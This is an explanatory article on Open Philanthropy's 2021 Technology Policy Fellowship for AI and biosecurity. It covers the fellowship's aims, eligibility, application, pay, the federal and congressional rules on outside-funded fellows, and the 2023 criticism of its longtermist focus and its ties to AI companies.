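# The Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship: its launch and design in 2021

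## What Open Philanthropy announced in 2021, and why

The Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship trained people interested in artificial intelligence (AI) and biosecurity, helped them find placements in US federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks, and paid for their time there. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, announced it in July 2021, and the first 15 fellows started work in 2022. After a second call for applicants that year, a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the program.

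Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of how much they achieve per dollar, and the foundation Good Ventures. It became an independent organization in 2017. Open Philanthropy says its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

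Open Philanthropy's interest in AI and biology came from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about events that could permanently damage humanity's prospects, and Open Philanthropy thought advanced AI and natural or engineered pandemics could cause such damage. Biosecurity means preventing and preparing for dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Open Philanthropy was mainly concerned with the most extreme outbreaks, which its *Biosecurity Scholarships* calls global catastrophic biological risks, events in which biological agents could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, and widespread disaster."

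Policy fellowships are well established in Washington. An outside body, often a foundation or a scientific society, picks an expert and pays them to work for a fixed term in a government office or a think tank. The office gets knowledge it would struggle to hire, at little cost to its own budget. The fellow gets a first job in policy, which is otherwise hard to get without previous policy experience.

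### The launch and the reasoning behind it

On July 20, 2021, Luke Muehlhauser, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, posted *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship!* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The organizers opened a question-and-answer thread there on July 26 and began replying on August 6. Applications closed on September 15. Open Philanthropy planned to choose finalists in November and December and have them working by the spring or summer of 2022.

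Many of the forum's readers were already longtermists, so Muehlhauser assumed they knew what longtermism was and did not explain it. He added in a footnote that people who had never worked on longtermist causes were welcome, so long as they wanted to work on related issues in the future.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the fellowship on the 2021 program page. It said that technologies such as AI and biotechnology can profoundly shape society, and that managing their long-term effects was one of its top priorities. Because US government policy will affect how those technologies develop and what they do, Open Philanthropy saw value in helping people who cared about these areas get experience of US policy work and find out whether it suited them. It wrote that fellowships had "proven to be a great way to do this."

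In the thread, the organizers explained that the program focused on the United States because much of the value of such a program comes from moving fellows into careers that include some time in the US government, and many of the most influential posts there require citizenship. They did not rule out a similar program abroad, and thought the United Kingdom was the most likely place for one.

The first two steps of the case are so broad that few people in Washington would have disputed them. The program depends on the last step, for which Open Philanthropy relied on precedent. It pointed to older fellowships that it considered successful and gave two figures to support its expectation that nearly all finalists would find a place. TechCongress, which puts technologists into congressional offices, had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020. The American Association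 for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows in 2019. These figures are good evidence that offices will take a capable person whose salary somebody else pays, but Open Philanthropy offered no numbers on whether a year in such an office changes a career, let alone a policy.

### What would count as success

Muehlhauser defined success broadly and without figures. He hoped that some fellows would go on working in policy, in government or at other Washington organizations. He promised mentoring to help them get such jobs, with introductions to useful contacts and workshops on how and when different institutions hire.

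Other fellows would discover that government was not for them, but Muehlhauser still saw value in their taking part. They might go on to work on AI governance at a technology company or an effective altruism organization, where knowing how policy is made in Washington and who influences it would help them do the job better. He also expected their friendships from the fellowship to last and to be useful.

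Muehlhauser thought longtermist policy work was short of "translators," people who can move between groups that do not easily understand each other: effective altruists and everyone else, researchers and policymakers, engineers and people without technical training. He recommended changing employers and cultures every few years to learn to translate. So he encouraged even people who were fairly sure they did not want a government career to apply.

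This standard is hard to fail, because a fellow can meet it either by staying in government or by leaving and continuing to work on something related. The definition is also in some tension with the answer in the thread about US government careers, where the organizers placed much of the value in people who do spend time in office. The two are consistent if the program mainly aimed to produce future officials and expected some lesser benefit from the other fellows. But Muehlhauser did not say what share of fellows should end up in government or set a date for checking.

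### What the program copied and what it changed

Muehlhauser named five existing fellowships as partial models for the program and noted which kind of placement each one resembled. The table follows his list, with Open Philanthropy's program in the last row.

| Program | Executive branch | Congress | Think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS Science and Technology Policy Fellowship | Yes | Yes | |
| Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Health Policy Fellowship | Yes | Yes | |
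| TechCongress | | Yes | |
| Council on Foreign Relations International Affairs Fellowship | Yes | | Yes |
| Scoville Fellowship | | | Yes, entry level |
| Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship | Yes | Yes | Yes, including entry level |

When someone in the thread asked how the new program differed from TechCongress and AAAS, the organizers answered that it would differ little for fellows. They planned the same individual training and placement help, and the same kind of events to build community within each class. They were also aiming to place fellows in very similar offices in Congress and the executive branch. The obvious addition was the think tank track, which neither TechCongress nor AAAS offered. Because the program combined all three tracks, a recent graduate and a scientist with ten years' experience could both apply to it.

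The larger change was that Open Philanthropy wanted fellows who shared its concern with the long-term effects of a small set of technologies, whereas TechCongress wanted technologists in general. TechCongress' *Applications are open for the 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellowship* mentions engineering, data analysis and cybersecurity alongside AI, and credits former fellows with helping to pass an open-data law and helping Congress go remote. TechCongress had grown out of a crowdfunding campaign by its founder, Travis Moore, and had sent 39 fellows to Congress in about five years. Open Philanthropy also looked for suitability for policy work, as the older programs did, but agreement with its priorities was a separate criterion. Its critics later emphasized this criterion.

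Open Philanthropy had also been funding careers in these fields for some years before 2021. Its *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* records about $570,000 in May 2018 for five people over three years. Its *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* records a $593,540 round for AI policy in March 2020. Muehlhauser was the grant investigator for that round (the staff member who examines a proposed grant), so the fellowship was his second attempt at much the same problem.

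Applicants for those grants proposed what they wanted to do, and Open Philanthropy paid for it if the plan looked promising. The later biosecurity scholarships worked the same way. Applicants from any country could request tuition and living costs for a master's degree or doctorate, or funding for an internship, a summer in a laboratory or their own research project. Applicants for the AI policy grants could be planning careers in industry, universities or government.

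The fellowship removed most of that freedom. Open Philanthropy explained in a footnote that the new program paid for a narrower range of activities and added tailored professional development. Fellows had to be able to work in the United States, live in Washington and take a full-time job in one of three kinds of organization. In exchange, they got help with things that scholarship holders had to manage alone, above all introductions to employers. This cost more. Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into the 2022 class, including running costs, about five times as much as it put into either earlier round.

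### Who ran it

Muehlhauser was the program officer responsible for Open Philanthropy's aims and decisions for the fellowship. A small outside team did the daily work, and one of its members, Remco Zwetsloot, contributed a lot to the idea for the fellowship.

Zwetsloot described the fellowship's origins in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had a doctorate in political science and had helped start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. While hiring for CSET in 2019, he kept meeting people who knew the technology very well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire a policy person and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people he turned away, but there were very few programs to send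 them to. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity that could receive the money, so Open Philanthropy took on the project under its own name for the time being.

Open Philanthropy kept very little say over the fellowship, according to both sides. Its spokesperson Mike Levine told Politico, in remarks reprinted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants until they could set up their own organization. He said Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training ..." The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted Zwetsloot as calling the relationship "really hands-off" from the beginning.

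Both were speaking in the autumn of 2023, when they had reason to stress the distance: *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) had just described a network of fellows, funded by Open Philanthropy, that pressed policymakers to put AI catastrophe at the top of the agenda. The documents of 2021 suggest a somewhat closer tie. Muehlhauser listed agreement with the funder's longtermist priorities among the qualities he and his colleagues would look for in applicants, and Open Philanthropy reserved a say in whether a fellowship could run for a second term. Most likely, Open Philanthropy set the aims and provided the money, while Zwetsloot's team read the applications, taught the finalists and made the introductions. If so, Levine's statement could be accurate and still leave out what the critics cared about.

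The reliance on outsiders also explains Muehlhauser's answer when someone in the thread asked whether there would be more rounds. He expected Open Philanthropy to want them, but he was unsure whether enough suitable people would apply, and even less sure whether it could find staff and contractors to run such a time-consuming program. He wrote that a lack of such staff and contractors would be the most likely reason for the program not to return. In reply to a follow-up question, he clarified that he meant a shortage of skills more than of hours. The work required someone who knew both Washington's policy world and Open Philanthropy's priorities, and few people did.

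### The second round and the handover to Horizon

Open Philanthropy took applications again in September 2022, for placements in 2023, and moved the deadline from September 15 to September 18. It rewrote the program page for this second round, so the terms on it, especially the pay, are those of the second round. The rewritten page, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, also reports that all 15 finalists from the first round had found placements.

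By then the contractors were forming their own organization. Zwetsloot and Joan Gass founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), a profile on a site for grant seekers. Zwetsloot has said that a separate organization was always the plan, with Open Philanthropy as one donor among several, and that the first cycle settled the matter by showing that policy offices wanted such fellows and that enough good candidates existed. A standing organization with its own staff also directly addressed the shortage that Muehlhauser had described. In August 2023 Horizon announced that "our 2023 fellows" were starting work. They had very probably applied through Open Philanthropy's page the previous September.

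Open Philanthropy continued its funding after the handover, giving Horizon launch grants. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports a further $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. It also reports $2.9 million in initial seed funding from Open Philanthropy. This appears to be the grant for the 2022 class, which Open Philanthropy recorded instead as money for the fellows, some of their hosts and the cost of running the program. Horizon also had other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

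Open Philanthropy no longer runs a fellowship of its own. A notice at the top of the old page refers people interested in AI and biosecurity policy to the funder's general career development and transition funding, which is close to what it was doing before 2021. That funding pays for graduate study, unpaid internships and periods of exploration at any career stage.

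## Who could apply and how applicants were chosen

Open Philanthropy drew up four applicant profiles for the 2021 round. Two were for think tanks, one for experienced candidates and one for entry-level participants, called junior fellows.

| Profile | Experience | Degree | Expertise | Particular skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch fellow | Several years of professional work | Graduate degree strongly preferred | Demonstrated expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology | Working in or leading teams, building consensus |
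| Congressional fellow | Several years of professional work | Graduate degree preferred | Same as executive branch | Fast-paced teamwork, coalition-building, handling several issues at once |
| Think tank fellow | Several years of research and writing | PhD or other highest degree in the field strongly preferred | Same as executive branch | Finishing projects alone, explaining complex ideas to lay readers; Chinese, Russian or data analysis a plus |
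| Junior fellow | Research or program support strongly preferred | Recent bachelor's or master's | Demonstrated interest is enough | Analysis, communication, operations; Chinese, Russian or data analysis a plus |

All four profiles also called for strong writing. Applicants didn't need policy experience, and Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to have none. It especially encouraged women and people of color to apply. Applicants could express interest in several kinds of placement at first, but eventually had to choose one.

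The "several years" of experience was a minimum. In *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship!*, Muehlhauser noted that policy fellowships often take people in their thirties or forties, and that many alumni of comparable programs had 10 to 20 years of professional experience. Students could apply as junior fellows if they would finish a degree by the spring of 2022.

### How loosely the rules were meant

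Open Philanthropy called its guidelines "loose and somewhat flexible" and urged people who doubted their eligibility to apply anyway. Forum readers asked about the degree requirement for junior fellows, and one wanted to know whether it was a preference, as at a startup that says it wants graduates, or a fixed rule, as in a hospital's IT department.

The project team, answering under the account name Technology Policy Fellowship, said that most think tanks fall somewhere in between. The degree requirement existed mainly because the organizations hosting fellows tend to value traditional credentials. If a promising applicant had no degree, the team might ask some think tanks whether that would rule the person out. Its decision would depend largely on their answers, because a finalist whom no host would take could not become a fellow.

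Open Philanthropy had more freedom in deciding what expertise to require. Muehlhauser wrote that "technology expertise" is a looser concept in Washington than in San Francisco. Someone who had worked in health technology could usually present that experience as relevant to AI or biosecurity, even if they had never built a machine learning system or worked on pandemic preparedness. For a junior fellow, a few relevant classes or a term paper might be enough. Consistent with this looser standard, the first class included a computational astrophysicist as an AI fellow, and its biosecurity fellows included a lawyer who specialized in nonproliferation and a former health reporter.

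### Citizenship and visas

Every participant had to be eligible to work in the United States, and Open Philanthropy could not sponsor visas. Green card holders (permanent residents) could apply, but their chances depended on the track.

- **Executive branch.** Many posts require a security clearance, which non-citizens find difficult to get. The team added that these offices are generally hesitant to take non-citizens at all, though permanent residents might be eligible for some placements.
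- **Congress.** Offices may legally take permanent residents and even some people on temporary visas, but individual offices can decide to favor citizens.
- **Think tanks.** The team expected non-citizens to have the easiest time here, and thought a green card holder should be able to work at any of them.

Open Philanthropy gave no figures for the disadvantage. NOAA Sea Grant's *Knauss 2026 Fellowship Key Talking Points for Applicants* (2024), a guide to the federal ocean agency's Washington fellowship, gives a rough idea. Permanent residents and dual citizens may find up to 30 percent fewer positions open to them, and foreign nationals up to 50 percent fewer. Foreign nationals may also need a federal employee to escort them in federal buildings and keep them in sight at all times.

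The organizers also hoped that fellows would later hold government posts, so they were mainly interested in people who were citizens or had a plausible path to citizenship. They thought visa sponsorship was unlikely even in later rounds.

The team also promised that non-citizens who wanted a career in US policy would not be at a disadvantage, as long as they could legally do the job they applied for. The two statements are consistent for a green card holder, who can normally apply for citizenship after some years, but they are harder to reconcile for someone whose work permit would soon run out.

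In 2022 Open Philanthropy replaced the general rule with a list. Fellows now had to be citizens, permanent residents or in their first year of Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students on F-1 visas work in the United States after they graduate. The F-1 students could apply only to the think tank track. The list made clear that some foreign graduates were eligible, but it excluded people with other work permits, who could have applied under the 2021 wording. Open Philanthropy attributed the limits to its host organizations. Horizon's call for applicants, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* (2024), was also open to citizens, permanent residents and students on Optional Practical Training.

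### The application

Applicants in 2021 sent in up to six documents. The program page gave the length limits, and the team posted the essay prompts on the forum after a reader asked about them.

| Document | Limit | What it had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| CV or resume | 2 pages | |
| Transcript | | Latest college or university record; optional after five years of work |
| Personal statement | 700 words | What the applicant wanted from the fellowship, why they would suit it, and their interest and experience in policy and in their field |
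| Short essay | 500 words | One specific policy on AI, biosecurity or a related technology that the US government should pursue now, and why it would help |
| Statement of motivation | 200 words | How the applicant's interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals on the societal effects of technology |
| Writing sample | 5 pages | Required for think tanks, optional for the other tracks |

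The writing sample mainly tested whether applicants could write clearly for non-specialists, such as policymakers. In the 2022 round, it did not have to be about technology, and an old college essay was acceptable.

Outside advisors helped review the applications, and applicants had to agree to let Open Philanthropy share their documents with these advisors. Open Philanthropy promised to use the documents only for selection. Finalists could revise anything before it went to a prospective host.

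Muehlhauser expected to give more weight to "fit" for policy work and to soft skills than to knowledge, because the training could teach someone how congressional committees work or which agency is responsible for what, but could do much less about personality or the ability to communicate. By fit he meant, above all, the ability to communicate with very different groups and to work well in a team, including with people one disagrees with. Previous policy jobs counted mostly as evidence of fit, which applicants could also show in other ways.

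This is a sensible rule for a program that includes training, but fit is hard to judge from a written application. Essays show how well someone writes but very little about how they behave in a difficult meeting. References and interviews are better for judging that. Horizon uses both for its 2027 class, along with written questions and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice to students that reprints Horizon's call.

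Open Philanthropy shortened the application in 2022. It kept the policy essay but replaced the personal statement and the statement of motivation with questions about motives and experience, each to be answered in under 200 words. It also made small changes to the profiles. For example, a graduate degree went from preferred to strongly preferred for congressional fellows, and earlier research experience became slightly less important for junior fellows.

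### Did the organizers screen applicants for their views?

Muehlhauser wrote in July 2021 that he and his colleagues would look for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities," as well as policy fit and relevant expertise. Every applicant also had to explain in a statement of motivation how their plans matched Open Phil's goals.

Open Philanthropy used milder language on the program page, which was for a general audience. It described the fellowship as being for people with an interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to the long-term societal effects of AI and biosecurity. Under this wording, a virologist could qualify on expertise alone, without much interest in the long-term future.

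The organizers changed the wording again for the second round, dropping the word "longtermist" and asking for alignment with Open Philanthropy's priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. In Politico in October 2023, Bordelon quoted a document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. It described suitable candidates as people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts." According to the same document, the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation."

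Spokespeople for Open Philanthropy and Horizon told Bordelon that neither organization screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Zwetsloot, who had run the first round and by then led Horizon, said the fellows held diverse views on whether AI threatens human existence. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he wanted fellows who were humble and brought "a variety of perspectives." Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, but that statement covers only who judged the applications, not the criteria they used.

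The denials and the documents can both be accurate, because a person can share an interest without holding a particular belief. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity may still want to spend a career on how it will change war or the economy over several decades, and could have answered the motivation question honestly and well.

Muehlhauser asked for applicants whose priorities, as well as interests, aligned with Open Philanthropy's. An applicant who thought biased algorithms deserved attention before any future catastrophe would have disagreed with those priorities, and a reviewer who applied the 2021 criterion as written could have held that against them. Posting the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum probably also affected who applied, since the forum attracts people who already take such catastrophes seriously.

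Agreement with the funder's priorities therefore counted in 2021, and applicants had to address it in writing. There is no evidence that they had to believe a catastrophe was likely, or that a reviewer turned anyone away for doubting it. Muehlhauser did not say how much alignment was "sufficient." The denials are weak evidence about the first round, because they date from 2023 and mostly describe Horizon's practice at that time. By then, Horizon had left the August 2022 language off its own fellowship page, and its call for the 2027 class has no criterion about long-term effects.

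The backgrounds of the first 15 fellows suggest that reviewers interpreted the criterion broadly. Three had worked at institutes that study existential or other long-term risks. But one AI fellow had researched algorithmic fairness and joined a think tank project on equity in government technology. Another had worked on bias at the Census Bureau and organized for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that held a Capitol Hill briefing in 2023 on the harm existing AI does to civil rights. Biographies are weak evidence of what people believe about catastrophic risks, and someone can worry about both kinds of harm. Still, a strict test of longtermist commitment would probably have produced a more uniform class.

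### The criticism of the long-term focus

The critics Bordelon interviewed objected to Open Philanthropy's whole network in Washington, which included the fellowship. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from the harms AI systems were already causing: biased results, misinformation, threats to copyright and weaker privacy. She expected this to lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies, such as a proposed license requirement for work on advanced AI. She thought only a few companies could cope with that requirement, so it would entrench the market leaders.

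Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction." He wanted to know what the claims were based on and how likely the predicted events were. He also argued that Congress has a very short attention span for technology and may act only once before it moves on, so if it uses that chance on remote dangers, the present ones will go unregulated.

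Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Levine said that Open Philanthropy also funds many groups that do not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. He argued that licensing rules would burden the large companies building the most dangerous systems and so help smaller competitors. Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions and leaves the agenda to fellows and their hosts. He gave auditing AI tools for equity as an example of fellows' work, which is close to Raji's own concerns.

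Scholars have had the same argument about AI debates in general. *AI and the falling sky* agrees with the critics that existential risk makes headlines and so diverts attention from immediate problems, such as how to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps that critics would need to prove. For instance, critics who say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment need to show that the talk caused the investment and that the investment then distracted people from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people more afraid.

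*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes experimental work by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that people who encountered existential-risk narratives became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. That counts against the simplest version of the distraction argument. The review also points out that the finding doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions. It therefore doesn't settle Venkatasubramanian's argument, which was about an institution.

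A fellow whose salary is paid by someone else gives an office more staff time, so the office can work on long-term risk without taking time from other issues. Fellows also work on other subjects. According to a committee aide, the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act. But a fellowship cannot add hearings or floor time, which were the resources Venkatasubramanian thought were scarce. Neither side offered evidence that the fellows had changed how Congress used them.

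Raji's argument about resources was stronger. She said that the loose alliance of civil rights and consumer groups working on present harms could not match the money and coordination of Open Philanthropy's network. Even if nobody in Congress was distracted, these groups had to build their own route into its offices, while Open Philanthropy's network had a well-funded one.

By 2026 effective altruism was also under attack from people who wanted less regulation of AI. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported that Trump administration officials, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, were denouncing the movement, and that opponents of regulation were using such attacks to discredit wider public anxiety about AI. Raji and Venkatasubramanian, by contrast, had feared that talk of catastrophe would keep Congress from regulating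 the systems already in use.

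## Where fellows would work and who would pay them

A fellow's choice of track decided what the year would be like, including the pace of the office and how many subjects the fellow would have to cover. Open Philanthropy set out these terms in 2021:

| Placement | Hosts named in 2021 | Main work | First term | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, offices in the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation | Research, policy documents, coordination between agencies, briefing colleagues and leaders | 12 months | 24 months |
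| Congress | Members' personal offices and committee staffs, none by name | Research, drafting bills, preparing hearings, explaining technology to members, building coalitions | 12 months | 24 months |
| Think tank, fellow | Brookings Institution, CSET | Leading research projects, briefing policymakers, publishing | 12 months | 24 months |
| Think tank, junior fellow | Brookings Institution, CSET | Research assistance, short articles, events, project support | 6 months | 12 months |

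Open Philanthropy wanted executive branch fellows to have the skills in the applicant profiles and to be able to handle the social and bureaucratic demands of working within and between federal offices.

Congressional fellows would have the least control over which subjects they worked on. An AI specialist in a senator's office, for example, could expect to spend part of the week on other issues. For these placements, Open Philanthropy wanted people who would be happy with that and drawn to politically complicated work.

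In October 2026, House members still appeared to employ nobody directly who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Texas Republican, said that every other office has someone who deals with AI when it comes up, but who also handles other issues. He was about to recruit a fellow to work only on AI. Committee staff supply most of the technical knowledge, and members' own aides adapt it to their member's priorities.

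Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all had to agree to a second term. Under Horizon, fellows could also spend the second year somewhere new. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a fellow could start at a think tank and then move to Congress or an agency, or do the reverse.

### Salary and benefits

Open Philanthropy gave no salary figures in 2021. It promised "competitive" pay that might vary with the type of placement and the fellow's experience, plus money for health care, relocation and professional development. It published amounts only for the second round, and the first 15 fellows may have received different ones. The table compares the second-round terms with those for Horizon's 2027 class, as Binghamton University reprinted them.

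| | Second round (2022 terms) | Horizon, 2027 class |
|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $70,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | No such level | $190,000 or more |
| Health care or benefits | $15,000 a year | $17,000 |
| Relocation | $3,000 if needed | Up to $3,000 |
| Professional development | Up to $3,000 a year | $3,000 |

Under the second-round terms, a fellow who moved to Washington and used the full development budget would have received $126,000 in the first year: $105,000 in salary, $15,000 for health care, and $3,000 each for the move and for training. The same person would get $153,000 under Horizon's 2027 terms, about 21 percent more, though part of the increase offsets inflation.

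Open Philanthropy did not say whether the $70,000 for junior fellows was an annual rate. If it was, as seems likely, a junior fellow who left after the first six months would have earned $35,000.

The health care money mattered because fellows living on a grant have no employer to provide insurance, and the government offices that host them may not offer a plan.

### Who paid, and what the first class cost

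Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly through a scholarship grant. It paid others through a think tank or a partner organization. The choice depended mainly on what the host required or preferred. Once Horizon had its own legal entity, it could pay salaries itself.

Open Philanthropy recorded $2,869,940 for the 2022 class, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. The total also covered some hosts and the program's running costs, so this average is not a salary. The average also combines junior and experienced fellows, whose pay presumably differed.

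As a rough estimate, if all 15 fellows had received the full $126,000 package offered in the second round, they would have cost $1.89 million, leaving about $980,000 for hosts, training and administration. The remainder would be larger if some fellows were on junior pay, and smaller if the grant also covered second terms.

### The law on outside pay in federal agencies

Bordelon wrote in Politico that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. Lazzaro (2023) repeated this in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and the Washington Examiner did so later. The claim is correct for federal agencies, but the Act does not appear to cover the offices of members of Congress or congressional committees.

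The U.S. Code's definition of "Federal agency" for the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and some legislative-branch bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not list House or Senate offices. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, may add "similar agencies" in the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with the Library of Congress. OPM's regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), name no member's office or committee.

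Under the Act, a university, a state or local government or a qualifying nonprofit can lend an employee to an agency for up to two years, and the parties can extend the loan for up to two more. All sides sign a written agreement. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023) lists philanthropies among those who can pay instead.

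Employees on loan can stay on their home employer's payroll, but federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to them. For example, they may not take part in a matter if they or the organization they are connected with have a financial interest in it. The U.S. Code sets these rules for people on loan from state and local governments, and OPM applies the same rules to nonprofit employees.

Agencies rely heavily on the Act. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that people on such loans filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022. Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of the practice in January 2023, after Politico reported that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was helping fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Cui and colleagues agree that outside pay raises concerns about accountability, but they argue that agencies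 often cannot get technical experts through normal hiring, and that the risk depends on the job. They worry more about someone on loan to a body that awards grants than about someone doing basic research.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow employees from other organizations, does not suit Open Philanthropy's fellowship well. The employee must have held a career position with the lending organization for at least 90 days, and a newcomer on a scholarship grant had no employer to lend them. The Office of Personnel Management also says that agencies should not use the program "to facilitate career changes" or offer permanent jobs to the people they borrow, but one of the fellowship's main aims was to start people on government careers.

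Agencies can also appoint fellows for up to four years under a hiring rule called Schedule A(r), which the Federation of American Scientists considers the option best suited to fellowships. The agency usually signs a memorandum first with the organization that runs the program. Open Philanthropy did not say which route its executive branch fellows took, so the 1970 Act may have played no part in the first class.

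### The rules in Congress

Congress sets its own rules on outside pay. Both chambers ban private subsidies for official work, whether in money or services, but make an exception for fellowships.

In the House, the exception covers programs that mainly benefit the fellow's education and do not give special interests an undue advantage. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), an outside organization may sponsor a fellow if it will confirm in writing that its program meets both conditions. Members should not give the fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, even indirectly. Fellows paid by an outside organization are not House employees, but the committee recommends that offices hold them to the House rules.

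The Senate has a similar test, and the supervising senator decides whether a program passes it. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* adds a stricter condition that a fellow funded by an outside entity "may not work on issues related to the interest(s) of that entity." Elsewhere on the same page, the committee applies the restriction to fellows funded primarily by a single company, individual or industry.

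Senate offices must also publicly report who pays a fellow and how much. They file these reports when the fellow arrives, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. A Senate Ethics Committee guide (2021) shows that the educational test and the reporting duty were in force before the first class started. Fellows earning at least $132,552 that year also had to disclose their own finances. The second-round salary of $105,000 would have been well below that threshold.

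The Senate allows a fellowship only if its main purpose is to educate the fellow, not to get the office's work done. This appears to conflict with what Open Philanthropy offered. It described fellows as full-time staff who would draft legislation and prepare for hearings, and offices want them because they lack such expertise themselves. Older programs such as TechCongress have the same problem, but offices have hosted their fellows for years, so senators seem to interpret the rule generously.

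### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Bordelon in 2023 that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could conceivably gain. Open Philanthropy had listed both activities among a congressional fellow's duties.

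Stretton described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress," and Bordelon's article described the ties to AI companies behind this charge. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president.

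Levine denied that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees. He said the OpenAI grant supported safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He and Levine pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and AAAS, also fund technology fellows in Congress.

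These replies answer the charge of financial gain fairly well, at least for Moskovitz and Muehlhauser. But Stretton also objected to policy interests, which Open Philanthropy clearly had.

His position is close to the Senate's guidance, which does not define "interest." If the word means a financial stake, an AI fellow funded by Open Philanthropy was probably acceptable, although Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic leaves some doubt. If it includes policy goals, the rule would exclude much more than this fellowship. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, for instance, could not pay for fellows to work on health policy in the Senate. This makes the narrower reading more plausible, but the committee could settle the matter by defining the word.

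David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation.

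The Senate's reporting rule only partly addresses his point. A senator can comply by naming Horizon as the source of a fellow's pay, but a reader of the form would still need to find out who funds Horizon. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In the first class, the funding for a fellow on a direct scholarship grant would have been easier to trace.

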